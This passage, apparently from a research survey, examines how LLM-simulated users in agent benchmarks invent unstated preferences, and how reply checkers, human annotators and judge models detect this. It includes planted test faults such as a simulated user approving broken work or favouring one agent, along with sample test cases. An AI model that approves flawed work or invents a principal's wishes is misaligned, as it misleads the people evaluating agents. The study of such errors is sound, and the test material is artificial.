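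Lee and colleagues also found that correcting one error can introduce another. They attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying many instructions at once. For example, a simulated user told that it forgot the 90-day limit might add every remaining condition to its next message and reveal too much. Their simulator ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they expect stronger models to have less trouble.

τ-bench has two simpler strategies for reviewing a simulated user's replies, Verify and Reflection. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Verify raised the fidelity score by about 1 point on average over the 18 cases, and Reflection lowered it by about 1.4. A general request to check the reply evidently isn't enough, so the checker needs a precise rule.

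### A small reply checker

A hypothetical checker, designed specifically to catch details the simulated user invents, reads the profile, the standing rules, the conversation so far and the candidate reply, but not the answer key. One standing rule is that the user has no preference about anything the profile doesn't mention.

1. List every fact, wish, choice and agreement in the reply, ignoring tone and phrasing.
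2. For each item, look for support in the profile, the standing rules or what the agent has established. An item has support if replacing it with an alternative would cause a conflict.
3. Accept the reply if every item has support, it reveals nothing too early and, if it ends the conversation, no goal is still open.
4. Otherwise, reject it and tell the simulator what is wrong.
5. After two rejections, send a fallback reply. If a profile line answers the agent's question, use that line in the first person. If not, say "Either is fine, just pick one" to a question about a preference and "I don't have that" to a question about a fact. If the agent wants consent, agree only if the proposal fits the profile and adds no extras.

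The earlier customer can take a morning or an evening flight to Seattle, and the profile doesn't settle which. When the agent asks which one to book, the simulated user writes, "Evening, please. I hate early starts." The checker lists two claims from this reply, that the customer wants the evening flight and that they dislike early starts. The profile doesn't support the choice, because "Morning, please" would fit it equally well, and it doesn't support the reason either, so the checker rejects the reply.

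The feedback should state that the profile gives no preference between the flights. If it only marks "evening" as unsupported, the simulator may try "morning", which is another invention. If the second attempt also fails, the agent receives "Either is fine, just pick one". Without access to the standing rule for cases where the profile is silent, the checker would reject that reply too.

In Mei Davis's case, the agent explains that it can grant only one of her two requests and quotes both sums. She replies, "Money's tight. Whichever gets me more back." According to her profile, she is in debt and prefers whichever option saves her more money, so her reply is a legitimate paraphrase. A checker that compares wording could reject it because "gets me more back" differs from "saves me more". The replacement test correctly accepts it because "whichever gets me less back" would contradict her profile.

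If the checker wrongly rejected a faithful reply and "Either is fine" were the only fallback, the agent might choose the exchanges and score 0. The checker would then have replaced a faithful reply with one that caused a critical error. This is why the fallback looks for a profile line first. Mei Davis would then say, "If I can only have one, I want whichever saves me more money." The test should still be strict enough to reject "cheaper" where the profile says "cheapest".

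Lee and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in their validator, which wrongly rejected valid behaviour in 10% of the 100 conversations they reviewed manually. In one example, a user asked about "hypertension" in general, but the correct database query, which only the validator had access to, required specific diagnosis codes. A reply checker with access to the correct answers would be prone to the same error, and its feedback could also leak those answers to the simulator.

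### Cost and shared mistakes

If the checker rejects one reply in ten, the simulator needs about 1.1 attempts per reply. Each attempt also needs a check, so the number of model calls per reply rises from 1 to about 2.2. A status list can add many more, since updating each part of a 12-part profile with a separate call every turn takes 120 extra calls over a 10-turn conversation. Updating all the parts together would take fewer calls but might be less accurate.

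The agent often accounts for most of the cost of running a benchmark. In EHR-ChatQA, the simulated user and validator cost about $0.004 to $0.007 per task, or roughly $9 for five runs of all 366 tasks. The total is about $95 when o4-mini is the agent.

Extra model calls help less if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a simulator invents an answer to 10% of the questions its profile doesn't answer, and the checker catches 80% of these inventions, so only 2% get through. If the checker shares the simulator's misreading in half of these cases, for example because both infer that a customer in debt wants a refund to her credit card, it can catch at most the other half. At least 5% then get through, and allowing more retries doesn't help because the checker accepts those replies the first time.

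Models from one family are likely to share some of these habits, since they often have similar training. In EHR-ChatQA, both the simulated user and the validator are Gemini models. *AcCoRD* uses GPT-5.1 as the user and also tests it as an agent, so the agent might correctly guess a default that another company's model wouldn't. Neither benchmark compares checkers from different families, so the size of the problem is unknown. Tennenholtz and colleagues checked their Gemini judge by repeating the evaluation with GPT-5.6. Under both judges, prompted simulators matched their assigned profiles more closely than the real people behind those profiles did. A benchmark author can do the same with a few hundred replies and read the ones on which the two checkers disagree, although this won't reveal mistakes that both families make.

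Giving the simulator less to do may work better than adding checks. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) limits its simulated user to answering clarifying questions from a short list of hidden details, usually just one per task. The simulated user declines to answer anything else, though it can correct a wrong value that the agent states. Human reviewers found no violations of its guidelines in 97 of 100 conversations. This approach suits tasks that the user can fully describe in one message, but a customer who negotiates, changes plans or has conditional wishes needs a freer simulator. For those tasks, it is worth logging the checker's rejections. If the same question triggers rejections in many runs, adding a line to the profile is more efficient than checking the answer every time.

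## Reading transcripts for invented preferences

A reply checker's log lists only the invented preferences it caught. To find out how many reach the agent, people have to read finished transcripts and compare them with the profiles, because an invented reply such as "PayPal, please" sounds like something a customer would say.

### Marking one claim at a time

Each annotator reads the profile, the standing rules, the customer record and the full transcript, including tool calls and their results. Annotators don't see the answer key until the last step, because if they know which card it lists, they may overlook a user who picks that card by luck.

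1. Split each of the user's turns into single claims. A claim is one fact, wish, choice, constraint, reported action or agreement. A "yes" contains one claim for each detail that the agent asked the user to confirm. Tone and phrasing don't count.
2. Mark each claim as stated, implied, contradicted or unsupported, using the profile, the standing rules and whatever the conversation had established by that turn. To tell implied claims from unsupported ones, check whether an alternative would fit just as well.
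3. Label each unsupported claim as a fact or a preference. If a record or a tool result could in principle prove it wrong, it is a fact. If only the user can settle it, it is a preference.
4. Open the answer key and judge whether each unsupported or contradicted claim is critical. Imagine an agent that makes no mistakes and takes the user at their word. If that agent can still earn the full task reward, the claim is benign.

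An option that the agent merely proposes can't support a yes. Zheng and colleagues add in their instructions to a judge model that an agent's incompetence doesn't excuse a false answer from the simulated user.

Some claims both contradict the profile and introduce an invented fact. If the profile specifies that the user doesn't remember a reservation number and the simulated user supplies one, the annotator should mark the claim as contradicted and record an invented fact.

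The last step is about an imaginary agent because the real one may have failed because of its own mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of how agents fail, annotators find the earliest step that directly caused a failure, judging from the transcript without rerunning anything. Annotators can judge a simulated user's errors in the same way, but a user's error can be critical even if the agent had already caused the run to fail.

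Annotators should also mark every question that the profile doesn't answer, including those the simulated user handled properly. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a simulator that rarely invents preferences is faithful or was rarely asked such questions.

### A worked transcript

Nadia Cole is a made-up customer of the τ-bench shop. Her profile gives her name and postcode, 60614. She wants to exchange a desk lamp from a delivered order for the brightest version in stock, and she doesn't remember the order number. Her account has PayPal and a credit card on file. The profile doesn't mention payment, but the answer key lists the credit card.

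The simulated user speaks six times. It opens with "I'd like to exchange my desk lamp for the brightest one you have. I sew in the evenings." When the agent asks who is calling, it gives the name and postcode. When asked for the order number, it says it doesn't remember. The agent finds the order and offers two lamps, one of 800 lumens and one of 1,100, and the user picks the brighter one. That lamp costs $12 more than the old one, so the agent asks whether to charge PayPal or the credit card. "PayPal, please," the user replies. The agent lists the details and asks for confirmation, and the user says yes.

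| Turn | Claim | Mark | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She wants to exchange the lamp | Stated | | |
| 1 | She wants the brightest one | Stated | | |
| 1 | She sews in the evenings | Unsupported | Fact | Benign |
| 2 | Her name is Nadia Cole | Stated | | |
| 2 | Her postcode is 60614 | Stated | | |
| 3 | She doesn't remember the order number | Stated | | |
| 4 | She wants the 1,100-lumen lamp | Implied | | |
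| 5 | She wants to pay with PayPal | Unsupported | Preference | Critical |
| 6 | She agrees to exchange her lamp for the 1,100-lumen one | Implied | | |
| 6 | She agrees to pay with PayPal | Repeats turn 5 | | Not counted again |

The remark about sewing is benign because the shop exchanges items without asking for a reason. The choice of PayPal is critical because a flawless agent would charge PayPal, as the customer asked, leaving the final database different from the answer key. If the agent had skipped the question and proposed PayPal itself, the customer would have invented the preference by giving the final yes. Both inventions would count under the groundedness family of Jain and Sandhu.

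The error rate for this conversation depends on the unit counted. The user invented something in 2 of 9 claims (22%), 2 of 6 replies (33%) and 1 of 1 conversations (100%). Published studies also use different units, so a rate means little unless the unit is stated.

### The τ²-bench study

The retail and airline error rates that Barres and colleagues found belong to a study of 200 conversations, in which GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The two annotators for each conversation had the simulator's general guidelines, the profile, descriptions of any user tools and the full conversation with its tool calls. They assessed every user turn on four criteria:

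- whether it followed the general guidelines
- whether it followed the profile's instructions
- whether it used the user's tools correctly
- whether it continued the conversation naturally and consistently

The first three criteria concern profile fidelity, but the word "naturally" adds human realism as a criterion, so annotators could count a faithful but stilted reply as an error. They also classed each error as critical or benign. The paper doesn't list the answer key among the annotators' materials, and without it they would struggle to tell whether an invented choice was critical.

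| Domain | Conversations | All errors | 95% interval | Critical errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 38–57% | 13 (13%) | 8–21% |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 28–54% | 6 (12%) | 6–24% |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 8–29% | 3 (6%) | 2–16% |

Barres and colleagues give only the counts and percentages. The intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of conversations and $z$ is 1.96:

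$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The true uncertainty is probably larger. The formula assumes at most one error per conversation, but the paper counts errors, and a conversation could contain two. It also assumes that conversations are independent, but the airline domain has only 50 tasks, so the 100 conversations must include repeats. Two runs of the same task share any gap in its profile.

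The paper's table lists three critical errors in telecom, but its caption says there were none. Three is more credible, because the introduction gives a rate of 6% and the appendix prints one of the errors. In that conversation, the user agrees to be transferred to a human and immediately outputs the transfer marker, which ends the conversation before the agent can make the transfer.

The discrepancy affects the conclusion. The intervals for the differences below come from combining the separate Wilson intervals (Newcombe's method).

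| Drop in error rate | All errors | Critical errors, if telecom had 3 | Critical errors, if telecom had 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline to telecom | 31 points (15 to 43) | 7 points (−4 to 16) | 13 points (4 to 21) |
| Retail to telecom | 24 points (6 to 40) | 6 points (−6 to 18) | 12 points (2 to 24) |

The data therefore support a fall in total errors, but with three critical errors in telecom, they don't clearly support a fall in critical errors. The rate of critical errors could have halved or risen slightly. A study would need about 360 conversations in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 12% and 6%.

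The appendix sorts the errors by kind:

| Kind of error | Airline (100) | Retail (50) | Telecom (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking turn-taking or dialogue-flow rules | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Ungrounded reference | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing constraint | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Ending too early | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Much of the fall in total errors comes from the first row. Without it, the rates are 28% for airline, 18% for retail and 16% for telecom, and telecom's rate is no longer clearly lower than either of the others. All eight telecom errors are early transfer markers. A developer could probably fix this in code by ignoring the marker until the agent has called the transfer function.

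The category closest to invention is the ungrounded reference, in which the simulated user invents or misstates a detail such as a payment method or an order's status. The drop from 15% in airline to none in telecom is clear (6 to 23 points), but the drop from 4% in retail is not. Yang and colleagues cite the lower total in telecom as a reason to restrict what a simulated user can say. The airline figure for ungrounded references supports their argument better than the total does, although telecom users also have fewer choices to make.

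We can't tell even from this category how many preferences the simulator invented. An order's status is a fact, but "my Visa" could be either a false statement about the account or a choice between two real cards. Barres and colleagues describe the ungrounded references in retail as typically benign and easy for the agent to recover from. That is plausible for an order's status, which the agent can look up, but not for an invented choice of card.

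### Three more error counts

In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) added a banking domain in which the agent has to search about 700 documents for the bank's rules. They sampled two conversations for each of the 97 tasks, with different agents. Two annotators familiar with customer service labelled each user utterance as error-free, benign or critical. Only 4 of the 194 conversations contained a critical error, such as made-up verification details or contradictory constraints.

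For the travel-planning benchmark *COMPASS*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) had an outside annotation service rate 198 user replies from 45 conversations. The annotators found a factual hallucination in 6.1% of replies, a failure to reveal information as instructed in 4.0%, and a failure to check the agent's proposal against the user's constraints in 0.5%. On a scale of 1 to 5, the replies averaged 3.9 for clarity and 3.7 for fit with the conversation. Qin and colleagues describe the error rates as very low, but that sentence cites only the 4% and 0.5% figures. The hallucination rate, which is the highest of the three and the closest to inventing preferences, appears only in their table.

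Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, an evaluation method for planning agents, read 50 τ-bench airline conversations by hand. The simulated user departed from its instructions in 11 of them. They sort the departures into four patterns:

- Lack of proactivity: the user asks for particular seats, the agent never acknowledges this, and the user doesn't follow up.
- Contradicted instructions: the user truthfully says it doesn't remember its reservation number, but when the agent insists, it claims to remember and makes numbers up.
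- Missing details: the user forgets to ask for an extra bag, even when the agent asks whether there is anything else.
- Misinterpretation: the user doesn't realise that the name in its profile is also its user ID.

None of these patterns covers a choice the profile doesn't specify, so a reader using only this list would have nowhere to record a reply like "PayPal, please".

| Study | Model playing the user | What the study counted | Result | 95% interval |
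|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, airline | GPT-4.1 | Critical errors per conversation | 13 of 100 (13%) | 8–21% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | Conversations with a critical error | 4 of 194 (2.1%) | 0.8–5.2% |
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-5 | Replies with a factual hallucination | 12 of 198 (6.1%) | 3.5–10% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o | Conversations with any departure from the instructions | 11 of 50 (22%) | 13–35% |

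These numbers aren't a sound basis for ranking the models. In the two airline studies, which come closest to a fair comparison, the older GPT-4o had departures in 22% of conversations, and GPT-4.1 made 47 errors per 100. But 19 of those 47 errors broke turn-taking or dialogue-flow rules, which aren't among the patterns that Kim and colleagues list. Without them, GPT-4.1's rate is 28 per 100, close to GPT-4o's 22%. The tasks also differ, because Barres and colleagues had revised the airline profiles.

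The critical-error rate is clearly lower in banking than in the airline domain, but the model is not the only possible reason. The banking profiles contain conditional rules for what the user does next. For example, the user must request expedited shipping if the agent asks about shipping, a choice that another profile might leave open. Even the best agent solved only about a quarter of the banking tasks in the main tests, so some conversations may have gone wrong before the agent asked anything difficult.

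Shi and colleagues call their rate comparable to the one in telecom. The numbers are consistent with this, but the telecom interval is so wide (2% to 16%) that many different rates would count as comparable. They also report no total for benign errors, so harmless inventions could be common in banking.

The travel-planning rate is per reply. The 12 hallucinated replies could be spread across 12 of the 45 conversations (27%) or concentrated in a few. Qin and colleagues also update the simulator's prompt at every turn with what the user has revealed and whether to reveal more, which leaves less to the model than a fixed prompt does. Chen and colleagues' 1.3% is also per reply, but their simulated user mostly repeats stored answers.

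### How many transcripts to read

Suppose annotators read *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no critical errors. This doesn't prove that the rate is zero, but it makes high rates implausible. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-r)^n$. When that chance falls to 5% or less, the study has ruled out *r* with 95% confidence. The number of conversations needed is

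$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

If the annotators do find errors, they need a larger sample to rule out the same rate:

| Rate to rule out | If they find no errors | If they find 1 | If they find 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

By this measure, the 50 telecom conversations without an ungrounded reference are too few to rule out a rate of 5%. The annotators should choose the sample size before they start, because stopping as soon as the count looks good makes the result too favourable.

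Repeated runs of one task add less information than runs of different tasks. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the effective sample size is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation in the banking study were 0.5, its 194 conversations would provide about as much information as 129 independent ones. It is usually better to read one run of each of many tasks than several runs of fewer tasks.

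The sample also has to represent the whole benchmark. Reading only failed runs finds critical errors quickly but exaggerates how common they are. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests the software that runs agents, warns that counts from its samples, which were chosen by score, are not estimates for the whole benchmark. A team that deliberately reads more failures has to weight its results to match the true proportions of failed and successful runs.

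The rate of invented preferences per silent question is more informative than the rate per conversation because it depends less on how many questions the agent asks. If one conversation in five contains a silent question, ruling out a 5% rate takes 59 silent questions, or about 295 conversations. It is much more efficient to prepare conversations that stop at a silent question and collect only the simulator's next reply, although those replies don't show what happens later in a full run.

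In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of industrial AI agents making up information, reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript. At ten minutes per transcript, two annotators who both read every transcript would need about 20 hours in total for 59 transcripts and 100 hours for 299.

### Reporting how well annotators agree

Both annotators should label the same transcripts independently, and the team should calculate agreement before discussing differences. Barres and colleagues used two annotators per conversation but don't report how often they agreed, so a reader can't tell how much the 13% depends on individual judgement.

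Percentage agreement is misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 conversations as containing a critical error, but only 6 of these are the same. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither flagged, which makes 92% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator flagged 10% of conversations at random, which is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Its 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.26 to 0.85, because so few conversations were flagged. The report should include the four counts (6 flagged by both, 4 by only the first annotator, 4 by only the second and 86 by neither), because readers can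 calculate any other agreement measure from them.

Each decision needs its own agreement figure, since annotators may agree on what the user said but not on whether the profile implied it. The decisions to measure are whether a claim is supported, whether it is a fact or a preference, and whether an error is critical or benign. *Beyond Final Answers* similarly calculates a separate kappa for each type of error, though between a judge model and human annotators.

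What annotators see can also affect how often they agree. In *Harness-Bench*, two people reviewed the same 100 agent transcripts without seeing a model's labels, and their complete sets of labels matched 97% of the time before any discussion. *TRAJDEBUG* instead gave its annotators suggested answers from three models. The suggestions help with very long transcripts, but they can push both annotators towards the same mistake and make their agreement look better than it is.

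After calculating agreement, the annotators can settle their differences by discussion or ask a third person to decide. The team should report which method it used and how many labels changed. If annotators disagree over what a profile implies, the team should recheck the profile, because two models playing the user may interpret it differently too.

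## Scoring the simulated user automatically, and testing the scorer

Jain and Sandhu's *UserProxyBench* tests seven simulators on 375 tasks and relies on a judge model to grade the simulated user. If two annotators each read one conversation for every task and simulator, at ten minutes per transcript, they would need a combined 875 hours. A judge model makes mistakes too, so its results are hard to interpret until someone has tested it on conversations with known errors.

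### Grading the user against its profile

Jain and Sandhu grade each conversation on pass-or-fail criteria, each tied to an exact passage of the user's private instructions. A separate verifier provides a second check. The grade does not depend on the agent's success, so a faithful user can pass even when the agent fails.

For Mei Davis, such a list might look like this:

- She mentions the return and the exchange together.
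- If she can have only one of them, she picks the one that saves her more money.
- She asks how much each would save.
- Her messages are very brief.

The User Fidelity Score is all-or-nothing. A conversation counts only if the user passes every criterion, and the score is the share of conversations that count:

$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} c_{ij}$$

Here *N* is the number of conversations, $m_i$ is the number of criteria for conversation *i*, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulated user passes criterion *j* and 0 if not. The score therefore depends on the number of criteria. A simulated user that passes each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 82% on tasks with ten criteria and 67% on tasks with twenty.

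Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model playing the user. The mean task reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the simulator. Of the episodes in which the agent succeeded, 24.4% contained at least one violation of the user's instructions, which cannot be detected from the task reward alone.

They sort violations into four families, whose effects on the reward differ greatly. They estimate that goal deviation, where the user drops or changes the goal it should be pursuing, lowers the reward by 0.515, while premature disclosure lowers it by only 0.043. An agent can hardly complete an exchange for a customer who no longer wants it, but a customer who volunteers everything saves the agent work. Among successful episodes, premature disclosure led the agent to make 1.06 fewer tool calls on average.

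Premature disclosure was also the dominant failure, so it largely determines the overall score. Suppose one simulator discloses too early in 30 of 100 conversations and never invents anything, while another discloses too early in 10 and invents a preference in 10 others. The first scores 70% and the second 80%, although the second is more likely to make a correct agent fail. The failure rate for the groundedness family is a better measure of inventions than the overall score, but it still combines invented facts with invented preferences.

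Tying criteria to passages of the profile makes each verdict easy to check, but it works better for contradictions of the profile than for invented preferences. If the profile specifies that Ivan Hernandez doesn't remember his email address, a criterion can require that he not give one. An invented preference has no corresponding passage, so Mei Davis could ask for her refund on a gift card and still pass all four criteria above. To catch this error, the list would need a general criterion based on the standing rules, such as "states no preference that the profile neither gives nor implies", and the judge would have to compare every choice she makes with the whole profile.

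The judge also overlooks some required actions that the user fails to take. Without using a judge model, Jain and Sandhu found 54 trajectories in which the user had missed a required action. In 23 of them (43%), the user had still passed every criterion. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 30% and 56%. A program can compare required actions with the tool log exactly, so it makes sense to use the judge only for what can't be checked against the log.

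ARGUS, the stack-based simulator, comes with a different scoring formula. Zheng and colleagues group their criteria into four dimensions: faithfulness, policy, goals and format. A conversation passes a dimension only if it meets all the criteria in it, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates:

$$\text{CBS} = \frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{S_{\text{faith}}} + \dfrac{1}{S_{\text{policy}}} + \dfrac{1}{S_{\text{goal}}} + \dfrac{1}{S_{\text{format}}}}$$

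A harmonic mean penalises one weak dimension more than an ordinary average, but it can still give a bad simulator an acceptable score. For example, pass rates of 95% on three dimensions and 50% on faithfulness give a score of about 78%. Zheng and colleagues report that their scores agree well with experts and with GPT-5.4. However, the same Qwen model is both the judge and the agent in their experiments, so it could interpret an ambiguous answer the same way in both roles and miss the ambiguity when judging.

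### Planting ten known faults

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested scorers by making simulated users misbehave in known ways and checking whether the users' scores fell. This is a more direct test than measuring a scorer's agreement with experts on ordinary conversations, which doesn't reveal which errors the scorer would miss.

The simulations were based on real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things like web apps, games and logos. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of the user, covering their goal, constraints, preferences, manner and conditions for stopping. A simulated user running on GPT-5.6 Terra then replayed the session with a new agent, starting from the same opening message. Each of these control replays had a faulty counterpart that used the same session, opening message, files and agent but had one deliberate change to the simulator's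 setup.

They ran five scoring suites on these pairs, their own and four adapted from earlier work. SimulatorArena's suite rates, among other things, how human the simulated user's writing and interaction seem. VISTA's suite checks the simulated user's consistency with its profile, knowledge and goal. SWE-Together's suite measures how much of the real user's guidance the simulated user repeats, and how often the simulated user corrects the agent or sounds frustrated. Sim2Real is the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, which measures resemblance to real people.

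For a pair *i*, the drop in a metric's score is

$$d_i = s(x_i^{\text{control}}) - s(x_i^{\text{faulty}})$$

A metric detects a fault if the 95% confidence interval for the average drop lies above zero. Some metrics, such as the distribution of message types, apply only to sets of conversations. For those, Zhou and colleagues drew 200 samples of 100 sessions each and required a drop in at least 97.5% of the samples. A suite counts as detecting a fault if any of its metrics detects it.

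| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | Earlier suites that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent favouritism | Excuses the mistakes of one chosen agent and praises it more warmly | None |
| Inherited complaint | Stays dissatisfied whatever the new agent does, because the real user disliked the original one | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts results that have errors or lack required parts | SimulatorArena |
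| Premature stop | Has at most half as many turns as the real user | SWE-Together |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Changed goal | Pursues a plausible alternative, such as a case-analysis report instead of a court petition | VISTA |
| Removed constraints | Forgets requirements that the opening message doesn't contain | SWE-Together |
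| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style, for example like a bureaucrat | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Co-debugging | Diagnoses the agent's bugs and proposes fixes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Switched language | Changes language after the opening message | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

The suite that Zhou and colleagues built detected all ten. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together detected six each, VISTA detected five, and Sim2Real detected none.

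The perfect result needs some caution because Zhou and colleagues designed both the faults and the winning suite. They designed the suite in response to gaps in the earlier ones, and held back no faults to test it on afterwards. Counting a fault as detected if any metric responds also favours suites with many metrics. A metric that a fault doesn't affect has about a 2.5% chance of seeming to detect it. With eight such metrics, all independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 18%. Sim2Real had only one metric, which could be tested only on sets of conversations, so the rule partly explains its zero.

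The failures of the earlier suites are more convincing, because several scores moved in the wrong direction. When the simulated user approved broken work, the control replay had the better composite score in only 34% of pairs for SimulatorArena, 37% for VISTA and 29% for SWE-Together. When Zhou and colleagues compared whole sets of conversations, the approving users scored higher than the controls almost every time on all three composite scores.

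Part of the explanation is that both metrics reward users who accept everything. Fewer corrections and less frustration improve SWE-Together's composite score, and SimulatorArena's includes a rating of the interaction. These metrics may be sensible for judging an agent, but using them to select simulated users would favour those who never object, even when the agent proposes a refund to a card that the profile rules out.

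The new suite has a similar problem with realism. Its control users talked for longer than real people, so cutting their conversations short made them more like the real sessions. Sets of these shortened conversations almost always scored better than the controls on the suite's combined measure of behaviour across sessions. The suite still detected the fault, because its separate scores for the individual user's goal, constraints and persona all fell. A realism score can therefore improve because simulated users have become less faithful to their profiles.

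### Detecting a fault is easier than finding the faulty conversation

A benchmark author may also want to discard individual bad conversations. This is much harder than detecting an average difference between matched pairs, because a faulty simulated user in a short, simple session can easily score higher than a faithful one in a long, complicated session.

Zhou and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen control replay scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They pooled 2,636 faulty replays covering five faults: changed goals, removed constraints, changed personas, switched languages and co-debugging. The best score in their own suite, the one for persona, had an AUROC of only 0.62. The best scores from SimulatorArena and VISTA each had 0.55, and the best from SWE-Together had 0.52.

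At 0.62, the scorer is of little use as a filter. A threshold that let through 5% of the faulty replays would keep only 10% of the controls, and one that let through 10% of the faulty replays would keep 17% of the controls.

The same persona score separated real users from faulty simulated ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.90. But it had barely separated faulty simulated users from the controls, so most of that success probably came from detecting real people's writing. Using real conversations as the good examples can easily make a scorer look better at finding faults than it is.

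Some control replays also contained errors, and a scorer that correctly marked these down would lose points in the filtering test. In one, the real user had chosen to make a YouTube channel about alternate history, but the simulated user chose digital mysteries, then picked a new name to match and asked for a black and navy logo with an orange accent. VISTA's goal score and SWE-Together's intent score were both a perfect 1.00, while the new suite classed the change as major drift. Claude Sonnet 5 also made a mistake that nobody had planted when it played the user in a separate comparison of simulators. Its profile required an 8K image, but it accepted a much smaller one because that would do for WhatsApp.

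The profiles could also contain the original agent's ideas instead of the user's. One real user asked for speech models that run on an ordinary processor, but the requirements in the extracted profile include two particular models that the agent had suggested.

People found the faults difficult to spot too. Two raters saw pairs of replays and picked the faulty one in each. They scored 56%, with half credit for "unsure", and agreed on only 51% of pairs. They did best on switched languages (68%) and approval of broken work (66%), and no better than chance on front-loading. Human labels on whole transcripts are therefore a doubtful standard for judging a scorer. Labeling one claim at a time might work better, but this study didn't test it.

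Zhou and colleagues also used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. It gives separate scores out of 100 for ranking agents as real users would, for behaving like real users as a group, and for preserving the individual user's goal, constraints and persona. No simulator led on all three:

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Group behaviour | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
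| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| *MIMESIS*, 9B model | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator whose ranking of the agents was closest to the reference ranking was only joint fourth at preserving the individual user. But the reference ranking is based on real users' reactions, labelled by a Claude model, not on whether the agents' work was correct. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of simulated customers, found that approval was unrelated to task success, so a judge can agree with people about satisfaction and still rank agents wrongly on task success.

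None of the ten faults is exactly an invented preference, because none makes the user settle a choice that its profile leaves open. The metric closest to measuring invented preferences is a groundedness judge, whose results Zhou and colleagues report in their appendix. It detected only one fault, the removal of constraints, possibly because a user with a thinner profile has to make more things up. The groundedness score rose for users who approved broken work.

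### A test with invented preferences

The missing test needs conversations in which the simulated user definitely invents a preference and similar ones in which it definitely doesn't. An easy way to get both is to keep the transcript and change the profile the judge sees.

Suppose a profile contains the line "if asked, you want the evening flight". The agent asks, "Morning or evening?" and the user replies, "Evening, please." This reply is faithful to the full profile, but if the tester deletes the line from the judge's copy, the same reply becomes an invented preference. The conversation is identical in both cases, so the judge can't tell them apart by tone or length.

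Deleting a line from the judge's copy tests the judge. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for models that advise people on Chinese civil cases, uses a similar probe to test its simulated client. It removes a fact from the client's material and then asks the client for it, so that experts can check for unsupported answers. Two legal experts each spent about ten hours preparing probes for 72 cases and assessing all 288 replies.

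A tester could build the set as follows:

1. Choose tasks in which one line of the profile settles a choice, and collect conversations in which the agent asks about it and the user answers faithfully.
2. Make a second copy of each profile without that line. Check that nothing else in the profile, the standing rules or the conversation implies the answer.
3. Add conversations in which a hidden instruction tells the simulated user to state a preference that its profile doesn't give. These matter because the user may go on to defend the choice or give reasons for it.
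4. Add faithful replies that a careless judge might flag, such as paraphrases and choices the profile implies.
5. Give the judge every case in random order, without any sign of which are planted.

The cases below assume a standing rule that the user has no preference about anything the profile leaves open.

| What the profile contains | What the agent asks | The user's reply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
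| "If asked, you want the evening flight" | Morning or evening? | "Evening, please." | Faithful |
| Nothing about flight times | Morning or evening? | "Evening, please." | Invented preference |
| Nothing about flight times | Morning or evening? | "Either is fine, just pick one." | Faithful |
| Nothing about flight times | Shall I book the 7 p.m. flight? | "Yes, go ahead." | Faithful |
| Nothing about flight times | Shall I book the 7 p.m. flight? | "Yes, evenings suit me better." | Invented preference |
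| She is in debt, but nothing about refunds | Credit card or gift card? | "Credit card. I'm trying to pay it down." | Invented preference |
| If she can have only one request, she wants the bigger saving | Which one would you like? | "Whichever gets me more back." | Faithful |

The pairs show why a judge goes wrong. If it flags "Evening, please" under both profiles, it is probably reacting to the words alone. If it flags neither, it isn't checking the profile carefully enough. The credit-card reply tests whether the judge accepts a guess from the persona because it sounds reasonable.

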